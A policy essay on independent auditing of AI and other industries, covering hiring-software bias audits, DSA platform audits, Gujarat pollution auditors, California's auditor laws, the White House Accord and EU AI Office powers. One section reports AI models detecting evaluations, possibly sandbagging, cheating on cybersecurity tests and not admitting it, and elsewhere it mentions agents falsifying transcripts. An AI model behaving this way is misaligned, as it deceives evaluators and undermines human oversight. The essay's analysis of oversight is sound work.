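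Greater access doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly similar to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The company said METR could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from that assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check many of the reasons behind them.

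### New York's audits of hiring software

OpenAI chose to invite METR in, while New York City tried to make outside audits mandatory. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers who use software to score or rank candidates for jobs and promotions. They must have the software independently audited every year, publish the results and tell applicants that they use it.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply, although other discrimination laws still apply.

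The best early evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, they found audit reports from 14 and notices from 12. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students also didn't apply for the jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

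Nobody can know whether 95% of employers broke the law, because each employer judges whether the law applies to its own practice. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use the same product, and only the one that said it gave the score the most weight would need an audit.

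*Null Compliance* takes its title from the problem that outsiders can't tell why an audit report is missing. The employer may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be withholding an unflattering audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered. Another said it had stopped using the software for New York jobs to comply, which might be a success or a way around the law, depending on how good the software was.

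Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Employers had a financial incentive to withhold bad results. The fine for a violation could reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 might help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer far more. This doesn't prove that employers hid bad results, but the published audits can't be treated as representative of all the tools in use.

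Even a careful auditor missed some things. Audits could leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. The law also binds the employer, but a vendor usually owns the software, so the auditor often has no access to the training data or the model's internals. The Spanish bank is in the same position.

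### Why the city rarely caught anyone

A determined regulator might still have found the missing audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found this enforcement "ineffective".

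*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide to the law, reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17. These were possible violations, which nobody had tested in a hearing. Because both teams reviewed the same companies, the gap is hard to blame on the law's vagueness alone.

The city relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them won't know to complain. Those who did want to complain might not have got through. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city, and only three reached the right place. The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

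New York City has promised to improve its enforcement of Local Law 144, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Better complaint handling would help, but the city would still need a way to find out which employers use the software. A public register of the tools, with a duty to explain any claimed exemption, would probably do more than a larger fine.

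### Yearly audits of the biggest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, avoids part of this problem. It puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publishes a list of them, so a listed platform can't quietly decide that the duties don't apply to it.

Under Article 37, each of these companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the company's duties under the Act, including how it assesses risks from the algorithms that choose what users see. Large accounting and consulting firms conduct most of these audits. In the first round, published in late 2024, EY audited Google and Meta, and FTI Consulting audited X.

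The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Negative opinions were common in the first round, which shows that paid auditors were willing to find fault. The public learns very little from the overall opinion without the detailed findings, because a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same opinion as one that fails twenty. A company that receives a negative opinion has a month to set out what it will fix or explain why it won't.

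Daphne Keller, a scholar of internet law at Stanford, argued more broadly in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that audits push platforms towards whatever they can count and document, at the expense of judgement about difficult cases. The Act, for example, requires the biggest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, which an auditor can check easily. It also requires them to assess and reduce risks to children and elections, but there is no accepted standard for passing. An auditor may end up confirming that the company followed its own procedure without showing that children are safer.

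### When the model knows it is a test

All these checks assume that a system behaves much the same when tested as when deployed. That assumption is getting weaker for the newest AI models, and monitoring them in deployment is getting harder too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening.

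Anthropic said in its 2026 risk report that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company thinks this may happen more often than researchers can detect. A model might look safer than it is because it behaves better than usual when it suspects a test, or because it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

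Cheating can push a score the other way, making a model look like a better hacker than it is. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated at least some of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, and others probed the testing software. When asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, and their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal it either. AISI now combines human review with an AI monitor to catch cheating, but it doesn't know how long that will keep working.

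An auditor can't correct test scores by assuming they are always too high or always too low, so the auditor has to look at how the model reached its answer. METR could do that at OpenAI because it had the transcripts, but an auditor of hiring software can't if they receive only a table of selection rates.

### When the company knows it is a test

In the Volkswagen case, the company itself prepared for the test, using software that recognised laboratory conditions from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not reflect how the car ran on the road.

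Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in cars and measured their emissions on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted the deception to US regulators the following year. The researchers could detect a problem without reading the software, but regulators needed much more evidence to prove the cause.

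An AI company could do the same by giving auditors a more careful model than its customers get. It could also get a similar result unintentionally, by training a model on so many safety tests that it learns to recognize them. The closest equivalent to a road test is for an auditor to buy an ordinary customer account, send realistic requests without announcing it, and compare the answers with those from the official audit. This should work well for a loan-scoring system, where an auditor could submit ordinary-looking applications through a cooperating bank.

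Making a test resemble ordinary use works less well for a general-purpose model than it did for Volkswagen's cars. Volkswagen's software recognized tests by a few fixed signs, which were absent on a real road. A language model may detect a test from an implausible email address or a story that is too neat, and the tester won't know which detail gave it away. Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts, with realistic systems around them, according to Business Standard. It also intends to keep relying on other kinds of evidence, which is wise. Records of real use are the best of these, but they contain people's private conversations and only the company can provide them.

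### Which check would catch which fault?

The Spanish loan from the beginning makes the comparison easier. Suppose the US company's scoring system has one of the faults below.

| Fault | Check most likely to find it | How it could escape |
|---|---|---|
| The system rejects far more women than men | A bias audit like New York's, using the bank's real decisions | The bank says the score is only one factor, so no audit takes place |
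| The bank uses scores but tells nobody | An inspector who can demand the bank's records | The inspector waits for complaints |
| The company never assessed the risks it was supposed to assess | A yearly audit against a list of duties, as under the DSA | The company writes an assessment that satisfies the auditor but changes nothing |
| The auditor gets a better model than the bank does | Unannounced tests through the bank's own connection | The company's software recognises the test applications |
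| An AI agent that collects applicants' data breaks into another company's files | An investigation of full transcripts, like METR's | The company sets narrow dates or supplies only part of the logs |

The first fault is the easiest to measure, and outsiders need access only to the bank's decisions, not to the US company. To measure the last fault, they need the company's logs. METR got most of these logs because OpenAI kept agreeing to supply more, but OpenAI could have refused at the end of the first visit.

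## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor?

A company that has to buy an audit every year can hire a different auditor the next year if it dislikes the current one. The auditor knows this, and so has a reason to soften a bad finding even if nobody at the company asks.

Nearly every kind of auditing has this conflict of interest. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no market in which someone other than the audited company hires the auditor. They mention a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

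Some of the pressure on auditors is unrelated to fees. Duflo and colleagues also cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. METR worked at OpenAI unpaid, but it still had future invitations to consider. There are very few frontier AI companies to audit, so an evaluator that offends one could lose a large part of its future work.

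### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce the conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm as its auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons of the year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

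The system was strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years. A team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification, and a plant that filed no report could be closed and lose its water and electricity.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Plants that disclosed their payments had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

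Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditor's figures matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

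The researchers also had the colleges re-measure pollution at some of the plants that had kept the old system. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, and a suspicious number were just below it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but standard audits led to citations for only 7%.

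Under the new arrangement, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants randomly assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance.

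This pattern probably arose because an honest audit put only the worst polluters at much risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when a plant polluted at more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The package did nothing about plants that submitted no audit, roughly 30% of each group in the first year. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. The results persuaded the regulator. In 2015 it issued guidelines requiring random assignment, according to *Strengthening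 third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the researchers' own network.

### Would the same reform work for AI?

Random assignment and re-checks depend on each other. Suppose an AI evaluator expects to lose next year's contract, worth $500,000, if it writes a harsh report. If one audit in five is re-checked, the evaluator still gains by softening the report unless the penalty for getting caught is more than $2.5 million. If a third party assigns evaluators at random, a harsh report no longer loses the evaluator the contract, so a much smaller penalty is enough. But without re-checks, a lazy evaluator could skip the work and keep the fee.

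Loan-scoring systems seem well suited to the Gujarat design. Many companies sell them, and an auditor can measure some of what matters, such as the difference in error rates between men and women. A second auditor could rerun the same loan files through the same version of the system ten days later and should get the same answer. Banks also have a supervisor that can punish them.

Assigning auditors at random would be much harder for frontier AI. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited fewer than 500 plants. Only a few organisations can test a leading AI model for dangerous abilities, so a random draw might have only three candidates. The AI company might also legitimately object to one of them, for instance because its staff had just spent months working inside a competitor.

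Re-checks of AI audits would be less conclusive too. Gujarat had a limit of 30 milligrams per litre for one common measure of water pollution, and auditors and re-checkers used the same equipment. There's no such limit for judging whether a model would help somebody build a weapon. If two teams disagreed, the regulator wouldn't learn which was right.

Understanding an AI company also takes longer than sampling a factory's waste water. METR needed three visits to OpenAI to discover that agents had falsified some of their transcripts, and a new auditor assigned each year would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and they warn that their results may not apply in other sectors.

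Concern for their reputations may not be enough to keep evaluators honest, which weakens one argument for letting AI companies choose from a small group of well-known ones. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but they add that recent US experience shows that even very concentrated markets don't reliably produce honest reports without a regulator watching. The big credit-rating agencies were well known before the 2008 financial crisis, and they still gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities.

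### Remedies that don't need a lottery

A regulator could keep a list of approved auditors and pick one for each company, rather than drawing names at random. The company could reject the regulator's pick if it gave a reason that the regulator accepted. This would respect real worries about trade secrets but prevent a company from shopping for a lenient auditor.

Companies could also pool audit fees by paying into a fund according to their size. The fund would pay auditors a fixed rate that covered the cost of doing the work properly, so a company could no longer use the fee to pressure its auditor. But if the companies' trade association ran the fund, auditors would have a reason to please the association instead.

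Most other remedies leave the company in charge of hiring the auditor and try to limit the damage. A cooling-off period stops auditors from joining a client soon after auditing it, or from auditing a former employer soon after leaving it. Auditors leaving to work for clients is a serious concern in AI, because a large developer can usually pay far more than a non-profit evaluator. But a long ban would discourage some of the few people who can do the work, so a year is probably a reasonable compromise.

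An easier safeguard is for the auditor to publish its fees, its other business with the client, what it examined and what the client removed from the report. Anthropic proposed a version of this in June 2026, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reproduces. An evaluator would see the company's full risk report and publish a review, including an opinion on whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. The evaluator would have to keep confidential information secret but would otherwise generally be free to publish, including complaints about how the company had treated it. This would be a clear improvement on METR's terms at OpenAI, although the developer would still choose its evaluator.

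Accreditation means an outside body checks an auditor's competence and impartiality before companies rely on the auditor's work. It would keep out people who don't know how to test a model. But Gujarat certified its auditors and limited how long they could stay with one plant, and nearly three in ten readings were still false passes. An accreditation body that never reviews finished audits can do little about a competent auditor who wants to keep a client.

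The United States faced this problem in company accounts after Enron, an energy company with a respected auditor, collapsed in 2001 and its accounts turned out to be false. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that supervises the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. It decides who may conduct these audits, inspects samples of finished work, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. The same law restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial markets regulator wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't agree.

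A board like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is probably the most realistic model for frontier AI, because it can work even if there are only a few auditors. Its inspectors would reopen some completed audits, read the underlying records and rerun a sample of the tests. The board would need the power to bar bad auditors from practising, and access to files that may be in another country. The PCAOB had a long dispute with China over such access.

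### Can the victims sue the auditor?

An auditor who might have to compensate injured people has a financial reason to be careful, whoever pays the fee. The dispute over PIP breast implants is a good test of how well this incentive works.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared to the authorities. EU law required an outside body to approve the company's quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification group. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It didn't examine PIP's business records or test the implants. French authorities established in 2010 that the company had been using the wrong silicone.

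Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for 40,000 euros. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, that a certifier in TÜV's position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to do whatever was necessary once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left national law to determine when patients could claim damages from a careless certifier, and Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

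French courts took much longer and disagreed with one another. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the appeal court's ruling in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent.

The courts in the two countries judged the same visits differently because they disagreed about what a careful certifier would have done. Someone suing an AI auditor would have an even harder time, since the profession hasn't agreed how many tests are enough or when an auditor should distrust a company's logs. After the scandal, the EU began requiring unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years. A specific duty like that helps both victims and careful certifiers, because it makes it easier to prove whether a certifier did its job.

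A large accounting firm can insure itself against a big liability claim, but a small non-profit that audits AI systems might stop auditing or limit its reports to questions that carry no risk. It would be sensible to settle auditors' basic duties before exposing them to unlimited claims. The Paris judgment came more than ten years after PIP's fraud was discovered, so lawsuits can't replace a supervisor who checks auditors' work while the product is still on sale.

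### California's two laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about who may audit AI. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside assessors that the state will designate as having expertise in AI risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 to 6, and no senator opposed the final version, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

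Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency designates the IVOs. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. The law sets no date for the first designation, so California may not have a working IVO until well into 2028.

SB 813 lets the assessed company pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency that designates IVOs must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the company's control. These conditions prevent a company from paying only for a favourable report, but they don't stop it from hiring a more lenient IVO the following year.

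SB 813 explicitly states that no developer has to use an IVO or have any audit as a condition of operating in California. IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes to their funding and governance, but they don't have to report what they found at any company.

The law is also much narrower than McNerney's original bill. The early drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, would have allowed the state's Attorney General to designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property and the victim sued the developer, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

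This protection would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also to look for the easiest certifier, and certifiers would have competed for their business. Lawmakers removed the protection in 2026. Under the enacted law, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a judge or jury can consider it with the other evidence. Removing the presumption was right because companies choose their own assessors, but it leaves developers with much less reason to pay for an assessment.

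A summer 2026 draft of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems and criteria for auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a basic standard for meeting the law and an "advanced" standard for going beyond it. The enacted version has neither standard, so California will decide who is qualified to assess an AI system but isn't required by the bill to decide how safe the system has to be.

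AB 1405 is stricter about the auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with California law, so an investigation like METR's, which OpenAI arranged voluntarily, would probably not count.

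To register, an auditor provides its contact details, any accreditations, the laws under which it works, a description of its services, and a procedure explaining its standards and the basis for its claims of accuracy. The law doesn't require an examination or a trial audit. The register will carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditors listed, which is fair because at first a listing will mostly mean that an auditor has completed the form.

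The rules on independence are more demanding:

- An auditor can't have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, although a reasonable audit fee doesn't count as one.
- It can't audit its own work, such as a safety control it designed for the client.
- It can't assign somebody who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
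- The people on the audit can't look for or accept a job with the client while the audit is going on.

Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text doesn't, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the report is finished. This is a significant weakening, because an auditor who hopes to work for the client soon has much the same reason to be lenient as one who is already negotiating.

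The law treats accountants who follow their profession's own standards as meeting its independence rules, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them. This makes sense for conflicts of interest, which accountants have decades of experience in managing, but following those standards is little evidence that an accounting firm can find a backdoor in a language model.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the client a signed report that includes the results, suggested fixes where appropriate, and any important gaps in the evidence or access. Disclosing the gaps is valuable because an auditor in METR's position would have had to report how much of the message board it couldn't trace. But AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone else, or require anybody to publish it, so the people who might be harmed may never see it.

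Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor a chance to contest the removal or fix the problem. Unlike the PCAOB, the agency has no duty to inspect a sample of finished audits, so it will depend largely on complaints, as New York City did with its hiring law. A client who is happy with a lenient report has no reason to complain.

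The two laws drew support from people who want compulsory audits and some who don't. The philanthropic investor Omidyar Network (2026) called the bills a "thoughtful and durable framework" in June, before the final changes. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards a system where more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called the laws a step in the right direction.

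Technology trade associations opposed the July version of SB 813. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early draft of AB 1405 as "premature", according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The Chamber's representative argued that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust. That criticism is still partly valid, because auditors need to follow recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist. But waiting for perfect standards would also delay rules against auditors checking their own work, and those rules don't depend on any technical breakthrough.

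### The White House Accord

Less than three weeks after Newsom signed the California laws, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

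The accord describes four layers of control over frontier models. Each company monitors its models during training and use, for instance for dangerous cyber or biological abilities, and makes sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses it (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

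The September text had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to White House wording quoted by Reuters.

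Under these dates, a company could hire its auditor a month before settling the minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and receive the first report a year later.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

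| | California's two laws | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company; for covered audits, from the state register starting in 2029 | The company |
| Who pays? | Normally the company, and an IVO's fee can't depend on the result | Not stated, but presumably the company |
| What standard does the auditor apply? | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | None yet; the companies will develop standards together |
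| Who must see the results? | The company | A committee of the company's board |
| What happens if a company hires no auditor? | Nothing under these two laws | No legal penalty |
| What happens to a bad auditor? | The state can remove it from the register | Not stated |

Zuckerberg called the agreement a "significant positive step" that should make people more confident in the technology. He has a point about the board committees, because a company's directors can demand answers from its engineers more easily than an outside evaluator can, and a written warning from an auditor makes it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know. The agreement would be stronger if the committee also had to choose the auditor and set the fee, as audit committees do at listed US companies, because otherwise the executives who want to launch a model can hire its auditor.

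Avani Desai criticised the accord in *Fortune* for failing to define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. The accord doesn't mention this practice, which California will forbid in covered audits from 2029.

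Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and she recommends minimum qualifications and accreditation where appropriate. Her company would benefit from both. Her description of the gap is accurate, and anyone can check it against the short text of the accord. Her proposed solution deserves more suspicion because rules written around established audit firms could exclude small research groups that are better at testing models. She accepts that technical evaluators and traditional auditors each lack some necessary skills, and that smaller developers need an affordable process.

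### Employees who talk to auditors

Even with a perfect contract, an auditor needs someone inside the company to explain the files and point out any that are missing. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how safe this is for the employee.

OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager attributed his dismissal to the way he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

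Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to be an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, but didn't publicly explain what else had happened. The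 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, did not say the firings were connected to the METR investigation.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, and there may be legal reasons why OpenAI can't publish its evidence. But even if OpenAI was justified, an employee who has heard only the public explanation could reasonably decide to tell the next auditor as little as possible, and the auditor would probably never know.

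The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and urged it to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. The blogger thezvi, who is very critical of OpenAI, welcomed this in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* but observed that the company would have said the same whether or not it meant it. He suggested judging OpenAI by whether the new rules are clear and good.

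An audit contract could contain such rules from the start. It could name the kinds of information that employees may share, give them a secure way to share it, and let the auditor interview staff without a manager in the room. If the company later disciplined an employee over contact with the auditor, the contract could require it to explain why to the auditor and the board committee. Under its reported terms with Apollo Research, OpenAI instead chooses which staff Apollo may talk to.

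AB 1405 prohibits an auditor from silencing or punishing its own employees when they report the auditor's misconduct, but it doesn't protect employees of the audited company who speak to the auditor.

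## What can a government demand to see?

A private auditor sees what its contract with the company allows. A government can demand more if a law gives it the power, as the EU's AI Act does for the European Commission over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts the Commission's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Commission exercises them mainly through its AI Office, which supervises these providers.

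The Commission has been able to use the powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and inform the businesses that build on their models, unless the model is free and open-source and falls outside the Act's "systemic risk" class for highly capable models. Providers of models in that class must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter, providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

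The US company that scores loan applicants for the Spanish bank is outside these powers, because it sells a system with a single purpose. But if it built that system on another company's general-purpose model, the Commission could investigate the model's provider. The scoring company could prompt that investigation, because businesses that build on a model may complain to the AI Office about its provider, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

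### Asking for documents

An investigation normally starts with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies. The second category is broad. If the Commission suspected that a company had run a safety test five times and reported only the best result, it could ask for the logs of all five runs.

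The request has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. A provider can therefore object that a question has nothing to do with any duty in the Act. It can't withhold information merely because it is a trade secret, since the Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential. The provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider is still responsible for anything they get wrong.

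The AI Office may also talk to the company before sending anything. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers when talks aren't enough.

### Testing the model

If the documents don't settle whether a provider complies, the AI Office can test the model itself. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act also allows a test to investigate systemic risks, even if the paperwork is complete. Either way, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It must also give the provider its reasons, the legal basis and a deadline.

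The AI Office may test a model for systemic risk after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it, but it doesn't have to wait for one. The panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*, and a simple majority of its members is enough, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work, if it can justify asking. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who criticised how little human time METR's investigation at OpenAI had, so the panel is unlikely to be easily satisfied.

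The Act says only that access may be through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Its officials may ask for the model's weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. They may ask for every level of access that the company's employees have.

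On paper, this is far better than METR's access at OpenAI. It is closer to the access Anthropic gave METR in October, except that Anthropic could have declined.

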